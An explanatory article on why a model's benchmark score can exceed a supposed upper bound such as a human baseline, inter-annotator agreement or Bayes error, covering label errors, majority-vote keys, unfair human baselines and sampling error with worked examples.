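# What it means when a trained model scores above its supposed upper bound

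## The kinds of ceiling, and what each one rules out

In machine learning, a ceiling is a score that people expected a model not to exceed. It may be the score of a group of human experts, the rate at which those experts agree, the score of a second model trained on better data, or a mathematically derived limit. When a model exceeds its ceiling, it is easy to wrongly take the result as proof that the model has outgrown its human judges or that somebody made a mistake. Which explanation is possible depends first on the kind of ceiling.

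### How a model gets its score

The usual procedure starts with examples that a person, the annotator, has marked with an answer, the label. A photograph might be labelled "terrier", or a film review "positive". The developers set some examples aside as a test set. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on most of the rest. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" the field depends on. Developers can do whatever they like with the training examples, and only results on the test set count for the ranking. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but they are tested in a similar way afterwards.

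The labels of the test set form the answer key. The metric is the rule that turns a comparison with the key into a number, in the simplest case the share of items on which the model and the key agree. A benchmark is the standard public form of such a test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its parts as a problem, a fixed split of the data, a metric and a leaderboard. They also say that for a test score to be a fair estimate of how the model would do on new items of the same sort, the model must be independent of the test items, the items must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

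The key is a reference, meaning whatever evaluators compare the model's answers with, and it can differ from the truth, meaning the answer that is in fact correct. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that for many tasks nobody can observe the truth, and that researchers have often mistaken agreement with human labels for correctness. It helps to distinguish three quantities: the score (how often the model agrees with the reference), the reference accuracy (how often the reference agrees with the truth) and the true accuracy (how often the model agrees with the truth). Evaluators normally see only the score.

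In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) had a person listen to 197 short clips of Tamil telephone speech and judge whether the speaker had finished talking, then gave the same clips to seven AI models. On three clips, all seven models gave the same answer, which contradicted the listener's. A second listening showed that the models were right. Until Santhoshkumar corrected the answer key, those three correct answers counted as errors for every model.

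A faulty answer key can also add marks. Suppose a teacher's key is wrong on two of a test's twenty questions. A pupil who knows every correct answer scores eighteen, so a pupil who scores nineteen must have given the same wrong answer as the key at least once. That pupil may have learned the error from the same bad textbook as the teacher, guessed, or seen the key. The nineteenth mark cannot have come from knowing more, unless the key has only one error and whoever counted two was mistaken.

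### Four things that people call an upper bound

A human baseline is the score that a group of people got on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the system, and choosing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Other test designers recruit specialists, or whoever is available online, and get a different figure. A model can score above any of these baselines without logical or statistical contradiction. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten English language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE.

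The human baseline on a leaderboard may not be any person's score. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, listed its human panel at 100%. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* traces that number to a selection rule that required at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, to have solved at least part of each puzzle. The post also puts the average participant at about 53% or lower. When Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, it was well below the listed human figure but well above the average participant. Passing a baseline proves that the model scored higher than the people tested, on that test and under those conditions, but not that it is better at the task.

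Inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people give the same label to the same item, is the ceiling that people most often get wrong. The usual thought is that a machine cannot agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement "approximates an upper bound for a classifier performance". *Rule Writing or Annotation*, on software that picks out noun phrases, made the related claim that an annotator's agreement with the expert key is effectively an upper bound for any system trained on that annotator's labels.

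Agreement between annotators does not cap a model's score, as a toy simulation shows. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who label each item yes or no with a probability that depends on a single number for that item. In the middle of the range their labels are close to random, so they often disagree. A simple statistical model trained on labels from both learns their tendency but not the randomness, because it always gives the likelier answer. On F1, a metric that balances false alarms against misses, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other, while the model averaged 0.67 against them.

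In the simulations, the model's lead grew when one annotator was stricter than the other, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The annotators came out ahead only in some of the runs where the researchers had withheld from the model some information that the annotators used. Real systems fit the pattern. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found 20 systems, across six papers, that scored above their annotators' agreement.

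They also offer two reasons why the belief has lasted. For decades most models were too crude to reach the agreement figure, and models tend to score higher on data where people agree more. Both make agreement look like a limit on performance, but a statistic can predict a score without limiting it.

A model that passes inter-annotator agreement therefore agrees with the annotators, on average, more than they agree with one another. It can do so while being consistently wrong, and the simulated model passed even though its annotators had only tendencies, with no correct answer behind their labels. Xu and colleagues prove that agreement does set an upper limit on the annotators' own average true accuracy, assuming that when one annotator is right the others are no less likely to be right. A model's accuracy may exceed that limit.

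A supervised ceiling comes from experiments in which one model teaches another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on the error-prone labels of weaker ones. To measure how much the bad labels reduced performance, they trained the same strong models again on correct labels and called the resulting performance the strong ceiling. They describe it as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows", and report that a strong model trained on weak labels typically scores below it.

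The supervised ceiling is the result of one training run, or the average of a few, with particular settings and a particular dataset. Results can vary even when the setup doesn't. Santhoshkumar trained one speech model three times with identical settings and an identical random seed, and the accuracies spanned 0.87 percentage points. A student that passes the ceiling by less than that may only have beaten an unlucky run. At most, passing the ceiling shows that the run on correct labels did not bring out the model's full ability. It may show less about how useful the student is elsewhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a student whose measured recovery of the gap between weak teacher and ceiling was 1537.5%, where 100% means reaching the ceiling. The same student transferred badly to another dataset of the same general kind.

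Strictly speaking, only a mathematical limit is an upper bound. The best known is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach given the inputs and how the labels are produced. Suppose two patients have identical scans, but only one of them is ill. A classifier given only the scans must give both patients the same answer, so it gets one wrong. A better model or more computing power can't prevent this, because the scans don't contain the information needed to tell the patients apart. For roughly this reason, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, expect the Bayes error to be higher for medical images than for ordinary photographs.

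The limit from a faulty key belongs here too, with one assumption spelled out: it holds for a model that earns marks only by being right. Santhoshkumar estimated that 97.1% of the test labels in the Tamil data were correct, and noted that a measured accuracy much above this "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener, and Santhoshkumar warns against treating it as a hard ceiling. (The best model stood at 86.13%, so the question had not come up.)

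If a model passes a limit of this kind, something is wrong with the assumptions, the estimate of the limit, or the measurement. An assumption may be false, as when the model has learned the annotators' mistakes along with their knowledge. The measurement may be at fault because researchers have fitted their models to the test set, which Ishida and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation for an error rate below the Bayes error. A short test can also produce such a result by luck, because the Bayes error is an average over an endless supply of items and a test set contains only some of them. Skill alone can't explain the result, although a very good model may expose a bad estimate of the limit.

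### Five explanations for the excess

The most ordinary explanation is chance or an unfair comparison. The test may have been short, the run lucky, or the people whose scores set the baseline may have worked under worse conditions than the model. This explains many claims of superhuman performance and is easy to check.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation, and they are common in some well-known tests. ImageNet-Hard is a set of photographs selected because image classifiers had failed on them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that between 42% and 48% of the errors counted against each of the five most accurate models were on images that its audit flagged as mislabelled. When a label is wrong, a person or model loses a mark for answering correctly and gains one for making the same mistake as the label. Either effect can lift a model's score above a human baseline, so an auditor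 has to look at individual items to tell which one did.

A metric artefact is a gain in score that comes from how evaluators compute the score, without any improvement in the model's skill. ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, allows a model five guesses per image and counts the answer as correct if the label is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". An answer of miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan counts as correct, while standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier counts as wrong, even though each of those guesses is reasonable for a dog sitting in a street.

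A model can also exceed a ceiling by fitting the quirks of the test. The crudest form is contamination, where test items or their answers were in the training data. Subtler forms include years of tuning against one public test set, and accidental cues that link questions to answers. Declerck and colleagues observe that systems can find such cues by comparing training and test items, while the people in the baseline cannot. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) concludes that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. The score alone doesn't reveal whether this has happened. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies using benchmark results to claim regulatory compliance be required to disclose whether anyone has tested the benchmark for contamination.

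Sometimes the model really is better, and treating every excess as an error would miss these cases. Xu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that, under their assumptions and with high probability, several models for judging sentiment and for drawing inferences from text were more accurate than the average annotator.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same result. On SuperGLUE, Declerck and colleagues found that people were tested on a small sample of the items while systems answered all of them, that crowdworkers on one task were paid $3.60 an hour, and that the answer keys contained errors. Any of these could account for part of a system's lead, but none shows that the system was not also better. Wrong labels can even hide real superiority, as they did on the three Tamil clips, where the models were right but were marked wrong. An auditor who finds one cause therefore still has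 to work out how much of the margin it explains and whether any is left.

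## How high a score against imperfect labels can go

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A model that answers every question correctly matches the key on the other 940, so it scores 94%. If another model matches the key on 960 questions, at least 20 of those matches must be on questions where the key is wrong. On each of those, the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, so its true accuracy is at most 98%.

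### The shared-error bound

Write s for the score, r for the reference accuracy, a for the true accuracy and e for the share of all items on which the model and the reference make the same error. Every match is either on an item where the reference is right, and there are only r of those, or a shared error. So s can't be larger than r + e, which gives

e ≥ s − r

and, since the model is wrong on every shared error,

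a ≤ 1 − (s − r).

A model that always gives the truth has e = 0 and scores exactly r. The argument holds whether the model's mistakes are independent of the reference's or copied from them. It requires that each item have one correct answer and that the score be the share of items where the model matches the reference, so it doesn't carry over directly to F1.

The bound is weaker than it may look. The model with 960 matches can still be more accurate than the key, because 98% is more than 94%. It can also be a good deal worse:

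| Questions out of 1,000 | Fewest shared errors | Most shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Matches where the key is right | 940 | 900 |
| Matches where the key is wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Correct answers that the key marks wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Truly correct answers | 980 | 900 |

A model that scores 96% could therefore be four points more accurate than the key or four points less accurate. Because the score is above the bound, some of the model's answers that match the key must be wrong.

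When a question has only two possible answers, a model that disagrees with a wrong key must be right, so its true accuracy follows exactly from the errors it shares with the key: a = 1 + s − r − 2e. In the example, if the model shares 30 of the key's 60 errors, its true accuracy is 96%, the same as its score. The score understates its accuracy if it shares fewer than 30 and overstates it if it shares more.

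Researchers have made opposite assumptions about which side of that halfway point a model falls on. Xu and colleagues assume that where the reference is wrong, the model is more likely to give the truth than any particular wrong answer. Under that assumption, they prove that the score is a lower bound on true accuracy, and they use this to certify models as better than people. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, considers medical tests with a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference errs, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error. In one worked example, the reference is right 90% of the time and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time. With no assumption about the errors, the new test's true accuracy can be between 80% and 100%. If the new test tends to wrongly agree for both ill and healthy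 people, the maximum drops to 90%.

In the study behind the US emergency authorization of BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, the test missed 15.4% of the infections found by the reference, a PCR test. But PCR also misses infections. Obradović assumes, from the medical literature, that PCR finds 90% of them and never gives a false positive. Under these assumptions, the antigen test caught 84.6% of that 90%, or about 76% of all infections. Its positive results in people PCR had found negative could add at most about four points. Its true miss rate would therefore be between 20% and 23.9%, higher than the published 15.4%.

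### When the reference accuracy is itself an estimate

In the example, someone had counted all 60 wrong keys. More often, an auditor re-checks a sample of labels to estimate r, so the bound is only as accurate as that estimate.

Santhoshkumar's figure of 97.1% for the Tamil speech labels is a weighted average of 99.3% on the clips where two sources for the label agreed and 93.5% on the disputed clips, which made up 37.7% of the test set. The figure is based on 197 clips. Even if they had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points either way, so a model could score 98% on this test without repeating any of the errors in the labels.

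The safe course is to work with a range of values for r. If the auditor knows only that between 40 and 80 of the 1,000 keys are wrong, r lies between 92% and 96%. A score of 96% requires at least 40 shared errors if r is 92% but none if r is 96%, so the score doesn't prove that there are any. Obradović recommends the same procedure for medical tests, which is to work out the range of true performance for each plausible value of the reference's accuracy and keep every result that falls in at least one of those ranges.

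An obvious objection is that nobody can know how accurate the reference is without a better reference, whose accuracy would also need checking, and so on. Obradović replies that treating the reference as perfect already assumes a value for its accuracy, and a less believable one. It also rules out in advance that the new test could be better than the reference. Some independent knowledge of the reference's accuracy usually exists, in medicine from autopsies or from how patients respond to treatment.

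For some tasks, r may not have a definite value. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and labelled them independently. They gave 13 language models the same instructions. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that had also divided the three humans, and clearer instructions raised agreement among the humans and between humans and models. Some apparent label errors are therefore disagreements over questions with two defensible answers. If an auditor accepts only one of those answers as correct, the measured value of r depends partly on that choice.

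### Why agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect model agrees with each annotator on 90%, because it disagrees only when that annotator is wrong. The annotators agree with each other less often because a mistake by either one can make them disagree.

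In general, two annotators with accuracy p agree on p² + (1 − p)² of the questions. A model with true accuracy a, whose errors are independent of theirs, agrees with each of them on ap + (1 − a)(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second gives

(a − p)(2p − 1).

If the annotators do better than chance, 2p − 1 is positive, and the model's score exceeds their agreement rate exactly when a is greater than p. So under these assumptions, a model that scores above inter-annotator agreement is more accurate than the annotators.

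*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three domain experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations, while a language model agreed with them on 95.7%. If the experts were equally accurate and all errors were independent, the formula would put the experts' accuracy at about 96% and the model's at about 99.5%. The model may be that accurate, but the same two percentages could also come from a much less accurate model that shared some of the experts' mistakes.

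Such a model is easy to build. Suppose a model trained on the labels of the first of the two annotators above learns to copy them, mistakes included, but also gets wrong 5% of questions that both annotators got right. It then agrees with the first annotator on 95% of questions and with the second on 77%, an average of 86%. That is higher than the annotators' 82% agreement with each other, even though the model is right on only 85% of questions and each annotator is right on 90%.

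Shared errors between the annotators have the opposite effect. If both learned the same wrong rule and make identical mistakes on 10% of the items, they agree with each other 100% of the time, but a perfect model agrees with them only 90% of the time. A model that scores below inter-annotator agreement may therefore be more accurate than the annotators.

The proof also needs the annotators to be about equally good. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%, with independent errors, they agree on 63.5% of questions. A model that is right 75% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with them on 65% of questions on average. That is more than they agree with each other, even though the model is less accurate than the average annotator, who is right 80% of the time. This happens because the weaker annotator lowers the agreement more than they lower the average accuracy.

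Independence is the assumption least likely to hold. Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models have trouble with the same texts. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, warns that models are often more consistent than human raters but may reproduce systematic biases.

### Real systems above the agreement figure

The survey of 20 systems mentioned earlier comes from Boguslav and Cohen (2017), *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. They first looked for the origin of the belief. They found six papers that stated it outright, some by leading researchers, but none gave a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find one either.

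The service then examined about 100 papers by hand, looking for systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. It found 20, whose tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes, detecting heart attacks in patient records, detecting deception in data from trials, and spotting misplaced stress in German spoken by French speakers. For these systems, median annotator agreement was 0.75 and median performance was 0.836. For the systems that fell short, the medians were about 0.76 and 0.59.

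Boguslav and Cohen also tried to rule out that the 20 were flukes. They found a rank correlation of 0.81 between agreement and performance, and reasoned that noise would not produce one. This argument is not very strong, because they had selected systems that performed above the agreement figure, and that selection creates a correlation by itself. Points scattered at random over the half of a square above its diagonal, for example, correlate at about 0.5. The 20 systems also came from only six papers, so they are hardly 20 separate findings.

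Comparing a model's performance with annotator agreement can also be misleading because researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and performance as F1, which doesn't. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison for tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero, but it is harder to defend for a yes-or-no question. In the deception study, the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20, and some of the system's lead over the annotators may come from the difference in scale.

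Still, one sound counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that nothing can exceed a limit. The survey was not designed to measure how often models exceed it, and its search excluded papers in which the annotators outscored the models.

### What the simulations add

Richie and colleagues avoid the mixed scales by using the same metric for both comparisons, and they simulate the annotators so that they can control everything else. In their first experiment, each item is a number x drawn from a bell curve, and each annotator answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The two annotators label separate halves of 1,000 training items, and both label all 100 test items. The researchers train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the combined labels and repeat the procedure 100 times. The F1 figures given earlier come from this experiment. The model's lead is wider on Cohen's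 kappa, about 0.35 against 0.16.

The result follows from the same arithmetic as for the perfect model, with the more likely answer in place of the truth. For an item at x = 1, each annotator says yes 73% of the time. Two annotators therefore agree 61% of the time, while a model that always says yes agrees with each of them 73% of the time.

Since both annotators follow the same rule, the experiment can also represent one person labeling the test items twice. So a person's agreement with their own earlier labels isn't an upper bound on a model's score either.

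The second experiment is more realistic. Richie and colleagues made one annotator stricter than the other, made both less random, and gave both a second piece of information that the model lacked. In half the combinations, they also made the model answer at random in proportion to its confidence, as the annotators did, to test whether its lead came only from its consistency. With three levels for each of the first three changes, there were 54 combinations, and they ran each 400 times. The model had the higher average F1 in 46 of them. In all 8 where the annotators scored higher, the model lacked information that they had, and in 7 of those 8 its answers were also random. The 46 included a combination that the researchers consider realistic, in which the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and differed slightly in strictness, and the model lacked some of their information.

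A model can agree with two annotators more often than they agree with each other if one is stricter than the other. Suppose one annotator calls a film review positive if it amounts to a score above four out of ten, and the other only if the score is above six. If 20% of reviews fall between four and six, the annotators agree on 80%. A model trained on both sets of labels will tend to put its cut-off near five. If the reviews between four and six are evenly spread, a cut-off of five matches each annotator on 90% of all reviews. None of the errors here are random, and there may be no correct cut-off for "positive".

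Richie and colleagues think the belief in an agreement ceiling has cost money and caused confusion. The 2015 paper introducing SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, justified collecting new labels partly on the grounds that models had reached the agreement ceiling on older tests. If agreement is not a ceiling, those older tests may still have been useful.

### Scoring against a majority vote

So far we have compared the model's answers with one annotator's labels at a time. Many test designers instead ask several people and use the majority answer as the key. This cancels some of the individual errors and raises scores for both people and models, so it is easy to make the mistake of comparing a score against the majority key with a score against one annotator's labels.

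With three annotators who are each right 90% of the time, make independent errors and answer two-way questions, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The expected agreement rates are:

| Whose answers | Against one other annotator | Against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| A new annotator or model, 90% accurate | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| One of the three annotators | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| A model that is always right | 90.0% | 97.2% |

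A model that is exactly as good as the annotators scores 87.8% against the majority label, so it appears almost six points better than them when its score is compared with the 82% agreement between pairs of annotators. Any model that is right more than about 84% of the time will appear to beat the annotators in this comparison.

The opposite mistake is to score each annotator against a majority that includes their own vote, as in the 91.0% above. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics. They report a "single-rater ceiling" of 0.741, which is the average share of the panel that sided with the majority. The larger side of a five-person panel always has at least three votes, so designers who chose by coin toss would average 0.69 by this formula, although a coin-tosser outside the panel would match the majority only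 half the time. Statistical tests in the paper found that the designers agreed more than chance would produce, but their agreement was only moderate. The 0.741 isn't a limit on models either, because a model that always picked the majority's favourite would score 1.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a fairer comparison. It leaves out one annotator at a time and measures whether the model or the omitted person is closer to the remaining annotators. Both are compared with the same reference, and neither contributed to it.

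Whether a model appears to beat human agreement can depend on the comparison used. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reports that its best model reached 79.9% agreement, against 79.2% between humans, and calls the model slightly more stable "against the gold standard". In another comparison, which the paper describes as more directly comparable, the model's agreement was 74.8%, below the human figure, although the model stayed slightly ahead on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

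The same problem arises with marks on a scale. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) treats each essay mark as a true score plus a random rater error, and considers tests that use the average of two raters' marks as the key. Averaging cancels part of the error. If the two raters' marks correlate at ρ, a program that always gave the true score would correlate with their average at √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)), which is higher than ρ. On one set of essays, the raters' agreement was 0.72 (1 is perfect) and the ceiling for a perfect program was 0.92. Two real programs scored 0.80 and 0.86, above the raters' agreement but below the ceiling.

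Uto also calculates what a program with the same amount of error as one human rater would score against the average. On a collection of essays by English learners, such a program would have scored 0.58. A program built on the language model BERT scored 0.54, so it was not as good as a single rater, even though its score was higher than the raters' average agreement with each other, which was 0.50.

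These formulas assume that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters are too generous to long essays, averaging their marks doesn't remove the bias, and Uto warns that the highest score a perfect program can get may then be lower than the formula gives. A program that has learned the same bias can score higher than one that gives every essay its true mark.

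## Checking the human baseline and the size of the margin

Most claims that a model has outdone people rest on a human baseline, which is itself an experimental result. The testers chose the participants, decided how to pay and instruct them, and turned their answers into a single score. Any of these choices can shift the score by several points, which is often more than the model's lead. It is worth checking how the testers measured the baseline and whether chance alone could have produced the lead before looking for subtler causes.

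### How people get their score

Researchers usually draw a sample of the test items, recruit people to answer them, and score the answers against the same key that the model faces. People new to a task tend to do worse than people who have practised it. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) reports human scores at several stages on one benchmark, designed to expose the weaknesses of language models. Five undergraduates on English courses scored 81% on their first 20 items. After training, they averaged 90.2% on 100 items, or 92.5% without the one student who failed the qualifying test. A model that scored 88% would have beaten the untrained students and lost to the trained ones. (Twenty items is a small sample, so the true effect of the training may have been quite different.)

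The comparison also depends on the time limit. *K-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 result from Wijk and colleagues on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. AI agents outscored human experts with a two-hour budget but fell behind them with eight hours, because people gained more from the extra time. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the time limit can still determine whether they or the humans score higher.

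The human baseline also depends on how testers combine people's answers. Suppose five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 88% does better than each person but worse than the majority vote. The best person's score is a third possible baseline. All three are legitimate, so anyone who claims that a model "beats humans" needs to specify which one they used.

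The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires most of these details for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, where a human baseline may inform a safety decision. Developers must state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

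### The human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

In 2023, Declerck and colleagues traced how the human scores on SuperGLUE had come about, along with those on SQuAD, a test in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia article. The people's conditions varied a great deal, even between tasks on the same leaderboard:

| Test | Items that people answered | How answers became one score | Hourly pay | Best system's lead, in points |
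|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (word meanings) | 300 of 1,400 | Average of four sets | Not stated | −2.3 |
| MultiRC (reading) | All 166 | Majority of four people | Not stated | +7.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five people | $17 | +2.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 100 of about 3,300 | Majority of five people | $23.75 | +3.4 |
| SQuAD1.1 | All | One person against the others | $9 | +8.3 |
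| SQuAD2.0 | All | Majority of about five people | $10.50 | +4.1 |

On SQuAD1.1, the testers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. They took one worker's answer to each question as the human prediction and scored it against the other workers' answers. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimates people, since the exact-match metric gives no credit for a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the others chose. On SQuAD2.0, workers had a minute per question and the testers took a majority vote. The best system's lead over people was half as large there, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two tests also have different questions.

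They suggest that low pay made people careless on some tasks, which is possible, but the table doesn't settle it. BoolQ paid the most, and the system still scored higher than people did. The table does show that "human performance" meant several different quantities on these leaderboards. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, and that without fairer tests nobody could claim that people were still better either.

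### What newer benchmarks report

Reporting has not improved much, at least for models that answer questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that each introduced a benchmark for such models. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the original studies were careful.

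They then measured how much the missing details can matter. They took 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, cut each down to two possible answers, and gave them to 120 people under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and the question came either before or after it. (Another 33 people answered some of the questions with all the original options.)

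In the online group, people who glimpsed the image before learning the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and took their time got 81.0%. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 scored higher than the first group but only 6 scored higher than the second.

Human scores depend on test conditions even without an unrealistic time limit like 80 milliseconds. Question order alone made a difference of 5.2 points among people who had as long as they wanted. The answer format had a larger effect. Restoring the original options (up to five) lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, so a model's score with two options is not directly comparable to a human score with five.

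Even the best of the four conditions may have lowered people's scores. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6%. Their participants saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to make out. V\* and two other benchmarks supplied 30% of all the questions, but 76% of the questions that strong models got right and the human majority got wrong. Some of the six models' lead may therefore be due to how the images were displayed. For a standard baseline, Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit, and allowing people to zoom in where details matter.

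### Doctors without their textbooks

In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 20% for experienced physicians. The comparison got a lot of attention and criticism, and most of the criticism was about the conditions under which the physicians worked.

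The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) consists of 304 published cases turned into interactive exercises. Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers and results. When the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, another language model compares it with the published one. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five medical roles, including one that proposes diagnoses and one that challenges the leading diagnosis. The version that scored 85.5% runs several of these five-role panels and combines their conclusions.

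The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each completed, on average, 36 of the 56 most recent cases, and they spent about 12 minutes on a case. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, and King and Nori add that the physicians had no colleagues or textbooks to consult.

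Microsoft gave two reasons for this. The cases are online, so a physician with a search engine could have found the answer, and some search engines now show AI-written summaries. The researchers also wanted to measure what physicians can do unaided, which King and Nori call "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

The first reason is valid, because a physician who looks up the published case hasn't diagnosed anything, but it only justifies keeping the physicians away from the published cases and from AI. A printed textbook would not have contained the answers, and a colleague who hadn't read the cases would not have already known them.

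The second reason depends on what one wants to compare. MAI-DxO could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, so it had no search engine either, and both sides worked from memory. That is a fair test of who remembers more medicine, but physicians are not supposed to work from memory on cases like these.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, make this objection and add that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The small number of physicians doesn't explain the 65-point lead. They averaged about 20% and the best scored 41%, which limits how much their scores can vary, so even in the worst case their average would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of under five points. It matters much more that all 21 were generalists, because the cases come from every branch of medicine and in practice a generalist would send many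 of these patients to a specialist.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They chose generalists because the cases were so varied, and they ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a hospital team. A team seems the closer comparison for the version that scored 85.5%, since it consists of several simulated panels.

There is less reason to doubt the scoring. In-house physicians re-graded a sample of diagnoses from both sides and disagreed with the automatic judge on only five, and in four of those they thought the judge had been too strict. The result therefore supports the claim that MAI-DxO does better on very hard cases than generalists working from memory. It doesn't show how much of the 65-point lead would remain if the physicians could consult books and specialists.

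A stronger human comparison for an AI system is the physician whose discussion of the case the journal published. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compares those discussions with the output of a system called CaBot. Across 22 cases, internal medicine physicians who did not know which text was which rated CaBot higher on all four measures of quality. This makes it harder to attribute AI's success on these cases to a weak human baseline, although the ratings measured the quality of the reasoning, citations and presentation, not whether the diagnosis was correct. When the physicians guessed which texts were human, they were right only 26% of the time, far below chance. They evidently noticed a difference and often mistook the AI's text for the human one, which could have influenced their ratings.

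### Whether chance could produce the margin

Few leads are as large as 65 points. When the gap is one or two points, luck becomes a serious explanation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an endless supply and derives the size of the error. For a score s on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

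For the difference between two scores from separate samples, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

Suppose a model scores 91.2% on 1,000 questions, and people score 90.0% on another 1,000 of the same kind. The standard errors are 0.90 and 0.95 points, so the difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 1.3 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +3.8. If the model and the people were equally good, the model would still lead by at least 1.2 points about 18% of the time. For the 95% interval around a lead of this size to exclude zero, the model and the people would each have to answer about 4,500 questions.

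If the people had answered only 100 questions, as they did on most SuperGLUE tasks, the standard error of their score would rise to 3.0 points and that of the difference to 3.1, and the interval would run from −4.9 to +7.3. Giving the model more questions would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the people's score.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence for some of the leads in the table above. On BoolQ, the best system led people by 3.4 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 3.2 points because people answered only 100 questions. On RTE, people answered 500 questions, and the system's lead of 2.4 points is about twice its standard error, which makes it harder to dismiss as luck.

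*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks and reported that people completed 72.36% of them. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a 75.0% success rate for the model on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". If both figures come from about 369 tasks, the 2.6-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about 3.2 points.

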